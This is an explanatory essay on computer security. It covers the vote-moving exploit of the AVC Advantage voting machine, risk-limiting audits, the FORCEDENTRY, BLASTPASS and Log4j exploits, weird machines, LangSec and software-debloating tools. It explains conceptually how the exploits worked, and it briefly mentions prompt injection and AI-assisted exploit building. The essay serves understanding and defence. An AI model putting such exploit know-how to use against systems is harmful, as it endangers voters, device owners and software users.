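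The team bypassed the restriction with return-oriented programming, a technique that one of its members, Hovav Shacham, had introduced in 2007. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores a return address, where it will continue afterwards, in a part of writable memory called the stack. An attacker who can overwrite the stack can replace these addresses with a list of others, each pointing to a few instructions that are already in read-only memory and end with "return". The processor runs the first snippet, returns to the next address on the list, runs that snippet, and so on, so the attacker does not need to add any instructions.

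The snippets can include instructions that nobody wrote, because the processor can start reading partway through an instruction. For example, the machine's software contains the bytes 01 02 00 C9, which tell the processor to load the number 2 and return. If the processor starts one byte later, it reads 02 00 C9, which means "store a value in memory, do nothing for one step, and return". The team found enough snippets in just 16 KB of the machine's code and data to carry out any computation. Security researchers call such an unintended computer a weird machine.

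The team still needed an ordinary programming mistake to overwrite the stack. Checkoway and colleagues found one in a program that is available from the main menu but that officials do not normally use during an election. The program let roughly a dozen bytes spill into the stack when it read a certain type of memory cartridge. Leaving the program out would have removed this flaw, and researchers have built tools to strip unused code.

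In the attack they designed, someone visits the unattended machine the night before the election, picks its locks and inserts a prepared cartridge. The attack program then makes the machine appear to switch off by turning off almost every light, while it keeps running on the battery. In the morning it simulates a startup. Voting proceeds normally, but when the polls close, the program moves half of one candidate's votes to another. It also alters the stored record of each vote so that the machine's consistency checks pass.

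The team had no source code or internal documents, but their vote-stealing program worked the first time they tried it on a real machine. The program took up just over 3.2 KB. Appel had bought five of the machines for $82 from a county that had paid $5,200 for each. The work took less than 16 person-months, and the team estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

The restriction on running code provided some protection. The team wrote that the attack would have been impossible without return-oriented programming, which appeared about two decades after the machine was designed. But voting machines can stay in service for twenty or thirty years, so a design may have to resist attacks that nobody has invented yet. The restriction did not protect against someone who opened the machine and replaced its memory chips, an attack that Appel and others described separately.

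### Pac-Man in three afternoons

The AVC Edge, a later touch-screen machine from the same company, was much closer to an ordinary PC. It had a 486 processor, 32 MB of memory and a removable memory card that held the election software. *PAC-MAN on the Sequoia AVC-Edge DRE voting machine* describes how Halderman and Feldman turned one into an arcade game in 2010. They removed some screws, took out the card, reformatted it on a PC so that the machine would start DOS, an old operating system, and added a program that imitates the hardware of a Pac-Man machine.

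Halderman and Feldman reprogrammed the AVC Edge voting machine in three afternoons without breaking any of its tamper-evident seals. In 2008, jurisdictions with almost nine million registered voters used the machine. Halderman and Feldman said they could have made it steal votes, but other researchers had already done that to voting machines.

Halderman and Feldman openly replaced the AVC Edge's software in three afternoons. The earlier team needed 16 person-months, but it had to work out how an undocumented machine operated, find a flaw and hide the result from poll workers, so the difference in time is not a fair measure of the benefit of narrowness. Still, nothing in the AVC Edge's hardware restricted it to counting votes, and whoever controlled the card could choose what the machine did.

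### A voting program of 460 lines

Making the hardware refuse other programs is expensive, as Dullien explained. A maker could instead keep the general-purpose hardware and make the voting program small enough for people to check thoroughly. Ka-Ping Yee, then at the University of California, Berkeley, built such a program, called Pvote. *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features* reports that Pvote has 460 lines of Python. The Diebold AccuVote TS, a voting machine of the time, had over 31,000 lines of code and related scripts.

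Most of the reduction comes from preparing the screens and sounds before election day. Designers put them in a file called the ballot definition, which also lists what should happen when a voter touches each part of a screen. The program on the voting machine shows the screens, plays the sounds, responds to the voter and records the choices. Officials publish the ballot definition so that anyone can try it on a home computer. They also publish the anonymous votes, so nobody has to trust the software that adds them up.

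Yee kept the program this short while making it usable by voters with disabilities. An earlier version worked only with a touchscreen, so it did not show how much code accessibility would require. Pvote gives the same information in pictures and sound and accepts input from a keypad or other device as well as from the screen.

Yee made the data larger where possible to keep the code smaller. For example, the images are uncompressed because unpacking compressed ones would need extra code. Yee also reduced the work of checking the ballot definition. With 20 candidates and three kinds of message, recording every message separately for each candidate would take 20 × 3 = 60 recordings. Storing names and messages separately takes only 20 + 3 = 23, and a reviewer no longer has to check that each candidate's name is the same in all three messages.

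Yee was particularly worried about programmers who plant flaws on purpose, since these are hard to find even in a careful audit. According to Yee's later doctoral dissertation, a security review of Pvote found no bugs in its code. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a proof because a review can miss bugs.

Some of the complexity has also moved into the ballot definition, which had to become substantially more complicated to support sound. The definition is in effect a small program that people have to check for each election. Pvote's 460 lines also depend on the software that runs Python programs and on an operating system. An attacker who controls either of those layers can bypass Pvote, so a short voting program does not resolve the concern in *Securing the Vote*.

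### The CrowdStrike failure

Hidden layers of software can also fail by accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on business computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These included shop checkouts and airport displays, which do only a few jobs but ran the same operating system and security software as office PCs.

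CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One of the update's rules for spotting suspicious activity used 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed. Because it ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st item, so testing had missed the mistake. As with Ariane 5, engineers had left out a check that would have caught an impossible value.

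CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed many of the computers, and staff had to restart them by hand and delete the faulty file.

A departure board that could run only its own display program would have had little need for CrowdStrike's Falcon security software. Checkouts would still need some protection on any operating system because they handle card payments over a network. CrowdStrike could also have prevented most of the damage by trying the update on a few machines first. But Windows added risks through features these devices did not need, and the software meant to reduce those risks could stop every machine that ran it.

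### Checking the result without trusting the machine

Unlike a crashed checkout, a voting machine that moves votes from one candidate to another can look perfectly normal. The Election Assistance Commission (2026), a US federal agency, says that over 90% of states ran pre-election tests on their machines in 2024. But in the attack on the AVC Advantage, the intruder arrives after the tests.

Election-security experts have mostly stopped trying to make voting machines trustworthy enough to rely on alone. Appel reports a consensus that voters should mark paper ballots, scanners should count them, and people should always check a sample of the ballots by hand. Experts keep the scanners because scanners that haven't been hacked count much more accurately than people do.

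A traditional audit checks a fixed share of precincts or machines, usually regardless of how close the race was, as Justia's *Election Audit Laws* explains. A risk-limiting audit continues until the paper records give strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, or until officials have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

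Lindeman, Stark and Yates published a method in 2012 for auditing vote counts reported by machines. Suppose the machines report 56% of the votes for Alice and 44% for Bob. Auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. For each vote for Alice they multiply the score by 2 × 0.56 = 1.12, and for each vote for Bob by 2 × 0.44 = 0.88. They stop and accept the result when the score reaches 20.

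If the election was really a tie, the average multiplier is

½ × 1.12 + ½ × 0.88 = 1,

so on average the score does not grow. If Bob really won, the average is below 1. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which gives the 5% risk limit. If the reported result is right, the score tends to rise, and the number of ballots that auditors need is roughly

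n ≈ 2 × ln(20) ÷ m² ≈ 6 ÷ m²,

where m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the votes.

| Winner's margin | Ballots to examine, roughly |
|---|---|
| 12% | 420 |
| 5% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000,000 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots must be sampled until the sample becomes a large part of the total. In a very close race, a full hand count may be less work than the audit. Other methods compare the paper with the machines' records of individual ballots or batches and can need a smaller sample in close races.

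The audit checks the machine's count against the paper ballots. A bug or an attacker can make the count wrong but cannot change what is written on the paper, and a wrong count makes the audit likely to continue to a full hand count. Officials choose which ballots to examine in public, after the machine results are reported, so that an attacker cannot know the selection in advance. They often roll ten-sided dice to produce a starting number, from which anyone can work out the full selection.

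A paper audit depends on officials keeping the ballots complete and secure. Someone who can remove or replace ballots can distort the audit's result without touching a computer. A paper audit is also impossible if the machine keeps no paper record, as with the AVC Advantage that Checkoway and colleagues attacked.

### American audits in 2025 and 2026

The United States still has no national standard for these audits, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). More than two-thirds of states checked their vote counts in some way after the 2024 elections, but far fewer used risk-limiting audits. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists five states that require one after each election: Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia. Texas officials count 16 states that use them. The figures probably differ because some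 states allow or pilot the audits without requiring them, as the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) notes.

In August 2025, President Trump called for an end to all voting equipment and postal ballots. Verified Voting (2025), a group that works on election technology, replied that no president has the authority to run elections. Getting rid of ballot scanners would remove the risk of hacked software, but officials would have to rely on hand counts, which are less accurate. States have instead expanded their audits.

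Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, under a law from 2021. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 dice to choose the ballots. The audit included the US Senate race, which James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points. By the method above, auditing a race with that margin would take only about 420 ballots at a 5% risk limit, but Texas compares ballots with the reported results, so its sample may differ.

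The audit checks a random sample of ballots, which can give strong evidence about the winner, and it expands if the sample does not. The former television correspondent Lara Logan was therefore mistaken to call it "worse than useless" for looking at only a fraction of the votes. She asked for a full paper count and an investigation of voters' eligibility, which a risk-limiting audit does not check. Another critic, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, also wanted officials to publish records of who had handled the ballots. Those records matter because the audit is reliable only if the paper ballots are.

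Georgia increased its number of audited contests from two to 20 for the 2026 midterms, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that auditors used a 5% risk limit and hand-counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches. Since one ballot can include several audited contests, they made 1,539,171 checks, and 99.98% matched the machine count. Officials said the remaining differences, about 300, were well within the error they would expect from hand counting.

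Many Georgia voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a ballot showing those choices in words and in a QR code. Voters can check the words, but the scanner reads the QR code, which they can't check. *Governing* reports that a 2024 law banned QR codes from official counts after 1 July 2026. Just before that date, legislators delayed the ban until 2028 and expanded risk-limiting audits, according to Verified Voting's *Post-Election Audits News* (2026).

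Auditors count the printed words on the ballot, so they can catch a QR code that does not match the text. But if the touchscreen machine puts the wrong name in both the text and the QR code, and the voter does not notice, the hand count will match the machine count and miss the error.

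## The FORCEDENTRY attack: an image decoder made to act as a computer

The attack on the AVC Advantage turned pieces of the voting machine's own software into an unintended computer. In 2021, Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates spyware, captured an attack called FORCEDENTRY on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It built a similar unintended computer from the drawing commands in a picture. The attack came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments. The sender needed only a phone number or an Apple username, and the phone's owner did not have to open or tap anything.

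Apple fixed the flaw that September. In December, Beer and Groß of Project Zero, Google's security research team, explained how the attack worked and called it one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

### A scanner format in a phone message

Apple's messaging service, iMessage, displays short animations called GIFs. Apple wanted them to loop forever instead of playing once, so the phone changed one setting in each file before showing it. Beer and Groß think the programmers probably meant to copy the file and edit the copy, but the function they used decoded the whole image and drew it again. It also ignored the ".gif" in the file's name and guessed the format from the contents. Anyone who could send a message could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders, with probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, although showing a GIF needs only one decoder.

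NSO Group's file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s that office scanners used to store black-and-white pages in very little space. A JBIG2 encoder looks for nearly identical shapes, such as all the letter e's on a page, and stores one copy with a list of the places where the shape appears. Even without an attacker, a poor encoder may mix up characters that look alike. Beer and Groß mention scanned invoices that came out with different numbers.

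A JBIG2 file can refine shapes in steps to correct small differences between them. Each step combines pixels, which are ones and zeros, using a logical operation such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or XOR (1 if the inputs differ). Normally these operations affect only the picture.

However, the decoder counted the shapes it needed in a 32-bit number, and a large enough total wrapped round to a small one, so the decoder reserved too little memory. On Ariane 5, a number too big for its space shut down the guidance units, but the program on the iPhone kept running. The attackers used the mistake to remove the limits on the page, so later drawing commands could read and change memory outside the picture.

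### Calculating with pixels

A designer can build any digital circuit from a single type of logic gate, as MIT did for Apollo's computer. One suitable type is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. JBIG2's operations can produce it in two steps:

a NAND b = (a AND b) XOR 1.

If a and b are both 1, AND gives 1 and the XOR turns it into 0. In every other case AND gives 0 and the XOR turns it into 1.

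Arithmetic also needs only a few such operations. To add two bits, a and b, a circuit calculates a XOR b for the last digit of the sum and a AND b for the digit to carry. Adding longer numbers takes more of these operations. The attackers' file used over 70,000 drawing commands to form a small computer that could add and compare 64-bit numbers and store intermediate results. The phone ran this computer while decoding a single picture.

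An iPhone puts its programs at unpredictable places in memory, so the attackers could not know in advance which parts of it to change. Their file had to search the memory and do arithmetic on what it found. In attacks on web browsers, a JavaScript program can do this work. JBIG2 has no programming language, so the attackers built a computer from the operations it does have.

### Weird machines

Hackers had talked about "weird machines" for years before anyone defined them carefully. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term through conference talks to a 2017 paper by Thomas Dullien, who later described the "anomaly of cheap complexity."

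In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien distinguishes the machine a programmer intends from the one that runs, as Howard and colleagues do. The machine that runs has many more states than the intended one. Some of these extra states are brief steps between two intended states. The rest have no meaning in the design, and Dullien calls them weird states.

A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state, in which the program keeps applying its usual operations to data they weren't designed for. Each new input triggers one of these operations, so an attacker can use inputs as instructions. The result is a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules. In FORCEDENTRY, the overflow led to the weird state and the refinement steps supplied the instructions.

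Dullien tests the idea on a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password gets back its secret, and the server then deletes both. The attacker can pause the program once and flip any single bit in its main memory.

Dullien wrote two versions of this server. In the faster one, each entry records where the next entry is. One flipped bit can make the program treat part of one entry as another entry, and Dullien gives a sequence of inputs that then reveals somebody else's secret. The slower version keeps its entries in a plain row and searches the whole row each time. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, which is almost no help when there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

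Both versions of the server do the same very narrow job, but how the programmer stored the data determined whether a single error was harmless. Limiting the server to a few functions was therefore not enough to make it safe. Dullien also warns that attackers can exploit programs that are not very complex.

### Why nobody can check every program

If a file may contain a program, a phone that inspects the file before using it cannot always work out what that program will do. By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

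The proof relies on an older result that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so it can't be correct for every program.

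Now suppose a different checker could always detect whether a program will ever delete a photo. Take any program that does not touch photos and add a final line that deletes one. The new program deletes a photo only if the original part stops. The photo checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. Similar arguments work for other behaviours.

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas a phone has a finite number of states that someone could in principle check one by one. In practice this makes little difference, because even the thermostat with four kilobytes of memory had too many states to check. The theorem also does not rule out proving something about one particular program, as Dullien did for the slower server. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be useful.

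### A ladder of input languages

Many inputs do not need to contain programs. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that much computer insecurity comes from formats too complicated for anyone to check properly. They treat each format as a language, whose grammar defines which inputs are valid, and rank these languages on a scale devised by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Their approach became known as language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

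| Type of language | Example | Can a program always tell whether an input is valid? | Can anyone always tell whether two grammars allow the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A date such as 2026-12-05 | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON, a data format with brackets inside brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Other context-free | A programming language in which an "else" could belong to either of two "ifs" | Yes | No |
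| Context-sensitive | A message that gives the length of its own parts | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | A document that is valid only if a program inside it finishes | No | No |

A program can check whether input belongs to a regular language using a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. To check JSON, it must also keep track of which brackets are still open, but it can always determine which grammar rule applies next without trying alternatives.

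The last column matters because two programs often read the same input. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack on the certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker requested a certificate for a name that began with "www.paypal.com", followed by a zero byte and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole name and saw a domain the attacker controlled. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Like the sendmail program and its compiler in Bishop's example, the authority's software and these browsers were built on different assumptions about the same data.

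*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, therefore recommends using no format above the second row of this ladder. It also recommends that a separate parser (the part of a program that reads input) check each input completely before the rest of the program uses any of it. The first recommendation is hard to follow because most network protocols and many file formats contain length fields, which put them in the fourth row.

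The evidence is also stronger for the second recommendation. Momot and colleagues examined 47 security flaws found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that following their advice would have prevented 35. Of these, 13 came mainly from mixing the checks with the processing and 11 from trying to use invalid input, but none came from a format that was too high on the ladder. The researchers were judging a method they helped to develop, and they studied only one library.

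*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) gives a similar rule for the Web. It advises people to publish information in the least powerful language that suits it, mainly so that others can reuse it. A search engine can read the prices in a shop's HTML price list, but if a JavaScript program creates the list, the search engine may have to run the program first, without knowing whether it will ever finish. The paper discusses security in only one short paragraph, which notes that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure.

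Some readers took this as a rule for designing anything, a reading Mendelsohn (2012) called "way too strong". The original text had already warned that using too limited a language can lead to clumsy workarounds. Neumann later objected to pretended simplicity for much the same reason.

### Whether a safer programming language would have been enough

The JBIG2 format does not by itself let a file perform arbitrary computations. Its commands could do so only because a bug in the decoder gave them access to the rest of the memory. A ban on formats that contain programs would therefore not have excluded JBIG2.

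A memory-safe programming language, which keeps a program from using memory it has not reserved, would probably have prevented the attack. The decoder would have stopped with an error, and the picture would not have appeared. On this view, the unsafe language caused the attack, and supporting many formats only made it more likely that one of the decoders had a memory error.

But memory safety does not help with other kinds of flaw. The certificate attack would work in any programming language, because neither program misused its memory. The same is true of commands hidden in a database query, or instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads. Sassaman and colleagues go further and say that all the flaws they discuss could occur in languages with built-in security features. This is hard to accept for one of their examples, writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory, which a memory-safe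 language is designed to prevent.

Rewriting 20 decoders in a safer language is also much more work than disabling 19 of them. If the phone had rejected every file that was not really a GIF, it would have stopped FORCEDENTRY even if no one had found the mistake in the JBIG2 decoder.

### BLASTPASS

NSO Group later attacked iPhones with another mislabelled picture. In September 2023, Citizen Lab reported an attack called BLASTPASS on an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. The attackers sent a pass for Apple's Wallet app containing a picture that was labelled as a PNG but was in a newer format, WebP.

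The BLASTPASS attack did not build a computer out of image operations, although WebP, like JBIG2, can transform pixels in steps. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025), Beer reported starting with a hunch that it did, which was "completely wrong". The compressed image took up only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of which served to trigger a memory error.

The attackers did not need a computer inside the decoder. They already knew where things were in the phone's memory, so they could work out the necessary addresses beforehand and write them into the file. Beer thinks they had probably learned the memory layout through a separate flaw involving HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices.

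BLASTPASS suggests that the main concern should not be whether an attacker can make a format perform arbitrary computation. Dullien's definition of an exploit requires only that the attacker break a security rule. Momot and colleagues describe a related attack through a font format that includes a complete programming language. The attack did not need the language's full power, so a somewhat weaker language would not have stopped it.

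LangSec's advice to check input before processing it fits BLASTPASS much better. The WebP decoder reserved enough memory for any valid table of codes, but it built the table before checking that the codes were valid. By the time it rejected the picture, it had already written outside the reserved memory.

### Isolating the decoder

Apple responded to FORCEDENTRY by reducing what a message could reach. BlastDoor, a part of iMessage with very limited access to the rest of the phone, already handled much of the incoming data, but iMessage processed GIFs outside it. In iOS 15, Apple moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor. An iOS 14 update limited the formats that the code outside BlastDoor would accept.

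BlastDoor made the later BLASTPASS attack harder but did not prevent it. In the samples Beer examined, the attackers used the picture to take over the decoder inside BlastDoor, but they needed another stage to get out. Beer could not recover that stage, which they had encrypted. Crash records from November 2023 suggested that the picture could also reach a decoder outside BlastDoor by a second route.

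Beer concludes that isolation makes an attack longer but does not necessarily reduce the attack surface that a stranger can reach at the start. Beer wants developers to map that surface and shrink it as "a top priority". On this account, isolation does not replace the simpler step of accepting fewer kinds of file.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple offers likely targets a much narrower iPhone through Lockdown Mode, which it announced in July 2022. A spyware expert quoted in Fortune (2022) expected it to raise costs for spyware companies. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* describes it as an "extreme protection" for the very few people who might face such attacks. Calls and plain text messages still work in this mode.

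Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up. The phone blocks some incoming FaceTime calls and most message attachments other than images, and it does not show link previews or automatically join insecure Wi-Fi networks. Some websites run more slowly or do not work properly because the browser no longer uses a technique that speeds up JavaScript, but users can exempt individual sites.

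These restrictions would probably have kept out a Wallet pass like the one in BLASTPASS. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Is Lockdown Mode for iOS and iPadOS*, the phone still decodes images in messages, and FORCEDENTRY arrived disguised as an image. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change other companies' apps, and in 2019 NSO Group got into iPhones through a flaw in WhatsApp.

Lockdown Mode has a good record against real spyware so far. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) quotes an Apple spokesperson who knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in this mode. It also reports that Citizen Lab had seen the mode block NSO's Pegasus and its rival Predator. Amnesty International's security laboratory had found no successful attack either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Apple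 still knew of no such attack in August, when Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reported that Apple had recently warned users in 110 countries about suspected attacks.

This record includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Some spyware also stops when it detects Lockdown Mode, perhaps because its makers do not want to risk exposing a valuable flaw. The mode still protects the user in that case, but the attack does not test its defences.

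On 3 November 2026, the security team Calif showed that it could take over an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that the team sent a specially made PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices. The team's software stayed on the phone after an update to iOS 27.2. Nobody outside the team knows yet whether the attack also works on a phone that already has that version.

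Calif's demonstration shows that a skilled team can get past Lockdown Mode, though it does not contradict Apple's statement about real spyware. The attack again used PDFs. According to MacTechNews' *Apples Lockdown-Modus geknackt*, Lockdown Mode stops Safari from displaying PDFs, but the phone can still open them in its Preview app.

Stefan Esser, a member of the Calif team, dismisses Apple's claims as mostly marketing. Esser argues that Lockdown Mode can only turn off functions, strengthen other protections, or make an attack that needed no click require one. That last change matters more than Esser suggests, because the target of FORCEDENTRY had no chance to refuse the file, while the victim in Calif's demonstration had to accept it. By default, an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts.

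Attacks like these may also be getting faster to build. Rechsteiner reports that Calif says it has access to an unreleased OpenAI model for cybersecurity and can use it to create attacks that need one click or none within a few hours. Such attacks took experts much longer to build during the period covered by Lockdown Mode's record, so that record is a weaker guide to the next few years.

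## Log4j, and experiments that remove unused code

A memory-safe programming language would probably have stopped FORCEDENTRY, but not the attacks on Log4j that began the same year. Log4j is written in Java, which is memory-safe, and the attackers used a feature that Log4j's developers had added on purpose.

Log4j records what other programs do. When somebody fails to log in to a website, for example, the website's software passes Log4j a line of text, and Log4j adds it to a file. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation, and anyone can use it for free. By 2021, developers had built it into thousands of other software packages.

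### A look-up that could run code

Log4j could also fill in details automatically. If text contained ${java:os}, Log4j replaced it with the name of the operating system, a feature its developers called a look-up. Look-ups are useful in a configuration file, where an administrator might want the name of each log file to include the date.

In July 2013, a Log4j user named Ko asked for another kind of look-up (Ko, 2013, *Lookup support for JNDI resources?*). Ko wanted to keep a separate log file for each application on a web server. Log4j would choose the file through JNDI, a standard part of Java that finds data and objects by name, sometimes on another computer. Ralph Goers, one of the maintainers, replied the same day that this "should be easy to do" and invited Ko to supply the code. The team accepted it a day later.

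In *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko had asked only for look-ups "in the configuration". But Log4j also carried out look-ups in the messages it recorded, and programs often record text from strangers, such as user names. An attacker could therefore type a look-up that named the attacker's own server. In *CVE-2021-44228*, the announcement of the flaw, Goers (2021) warned that this could make the program load and run code from that server.

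Log4j and JNDI already provided every step of the attack, so the attackers did not have to build a weird machine. Each part worked as its programmers had designed it, but nobody had meant to let strangers run code. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes the flaw as "unintended functionality". This was the first investigation by the board, which the US government had set up to study major computer security incidents.

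Users had already noticed that look-ups in messages caused trouble. In Apache's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, one complained that Log4j tried to interpret text from another program instead of just recording it, and suggested turning look-ups off by default. The developers added a way to turn them off in version 2.7, and Kozak's *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups* later led to a single switch for the whole program. Message look-ups still stayed on by default.

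### Finding it and taking it out

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before Apache released a fix. Analysts at NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

Many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j. Apache keeps no list of its users, and the library often sits inside other libraries. Klauke, Ponta and colleagues (2025), in *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools*, cite an average of 36 libraries in an industrial software project, of which 80% are there only because another library needs them. The review board reports that one US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. At 2,000 working hours a year, this comes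 to

33,000 ÷ 2,000 = 16.5 years

of work for one person.

The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. This finding is uncertain because many organisations did not collect information about such attacks.

Apache's first fix, version 2.15.0, turned message lookups off by default. Apache's *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, which proposed the change, argued that the feature was confusing and made Log4j search every message for something nobody seemed to use. Searches of two large programming websites had found no sign of anyone using it.

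The fix proved incomplete in some configurations. By 14 December, according to The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021), Apache had released version 2.16, which removed message look-ups and disabled JNDI by default.

The older switches were not enough either, because a few other routes through the program could still trigger a look-up. Marinho, a security researcher at Morphus Labs, reported that Apache advised people who could not upgrade to delete the file containing the JNDI look-up from their copy of Log4j. NIST's control on least functionality allows organisations to disable functions they do not need, but disabling the look-up in Log4j left code that an attacker could still reach.

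### How a tool decides what is unused

Deleting that file by hand was a simple case of debloating, which means removing code that a program or its users do not need. Researchers have built many tools to do this automatically. *SoK* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies the tools by their inputs and outputs, how they remove code and how researchers evaluate them.

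Some unneeded code is useless to everyone, such as a library function that the program never calls. Other code is useful to some people but not others, such as an image viewer's support for an obsolete file format that only a museum still uses. Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) explain how tools look for both kinds in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*.

Many tools run the program on user-supplied tests of everything it should still do, then remove the code that did not run. A tool called Chisel works by trial and error instead. It deletes some code, rebuilds the program, repeats the tests and restores the code if a test fails.

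Other tools rely on configuration. The user specifies the exact command or settings with which the program will always run, and the tool can remove any branch that those settings rule out.

With a third method, the user supplies only the program. The tool finds which functions can call which others and removes library functions that the program cannot reach.

The command mkdir, which creates folders on Unix systems, shows how the methods differ. Its option -m sets who may use the new folder, and -p also creates any missing folders above it. In simplified form, part of the program works like this:

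if the user typed -p: create_parents = yes  
if create_parents = yes: run make_path  
otherwise: run make_dir  
if make_dir fails: print "cannot create directory"

Suppose a company uses only -m. A programmer can delete the first line, after which create_parents is never "yes". The second line then does nothing, so the programmer can delete it and the whole make_path function. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) trimmed the real program by hand in this way, from 5,673 lines to 2,967.

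A tool given the settings can apply the same reasoning. A tool that only traces calls would keep make_path, because the original program can still reach it. A tool that relies on test runs would remove make_path, but it would also remove the error message if every test successfully created a folder. Cov, one of the tools that Bilal and colleagues examined, did this. To prevent it, a tester would have to make folder creation fail, for instance by simulating a faulty disk.

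### Programs that break after trimming

Researchers used to judge debloating tools largely by running more tests, but these can miss the same rare situations as the tests that guided the tool. Bilal and colleagues instead compared the tools' output with programs trimmed by hand. Two researchers separately trimmed each of 11 programs to one function, deciding line by line what that function needed. Their average agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

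The table shows the average results for seven tools. Each tool's average excludes the programs it could not process. The figures for the last three tools count whole functions instead of lines, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Tool | Main evidence it uses | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Test runs | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | Test runs | 71% | 9% |
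| Cov | Test runs | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Test runs and code analysis | 29% | 57% |
| Trimmer | Configuration | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | Configuration | 5% | 85% |
| OCCAM | Configuration | 0% | 80% |

The tools that removed most of the unneeded code also removed most of the needed code. Some of the researchers had helped build Blade, Trimmer and OCCAM, so they had little reason to exaggerate these failures. Eleven programs is a small sample, though, and nine of them are basic Unix commands.

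Some of the removed code protected against rare but serious mistakes. On Unix, every folder contains an entry called "." for itself and another called ".." for the folder above. The rm command, which deletes files, normally skips both. Blade removed the check that skips them, then tested the damaged program. During the test, rm deleted a folder of essential system programs on the test machine, and Blade crashed.

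Other damage would be harder to notice. Blade removed the locks that stop two parts of a sorting program from changing the same list at once. The program might pass every test and fail only under heavy load. In uniq, which removes repeated lines, three tools deleted the code that stops the program when a user gives it too many file names, so the trimmed program could run forever.

Keeping extra code was not always safe either. Bilal and colleagues used CovA to reduce gzip, which compresses and decompresses files, to decompression only. CovA left fragments of the compression code behind. When a user tried to compress a file, the trimmed program deleted the original without creating a compressed copy.

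Better tests could prevent some of these failures, but they would have to cover faults in the machine as well as unusual requests from the user. For code that coordinates several parts of a program, tests might also need to reproduce timing that rarely occurs.

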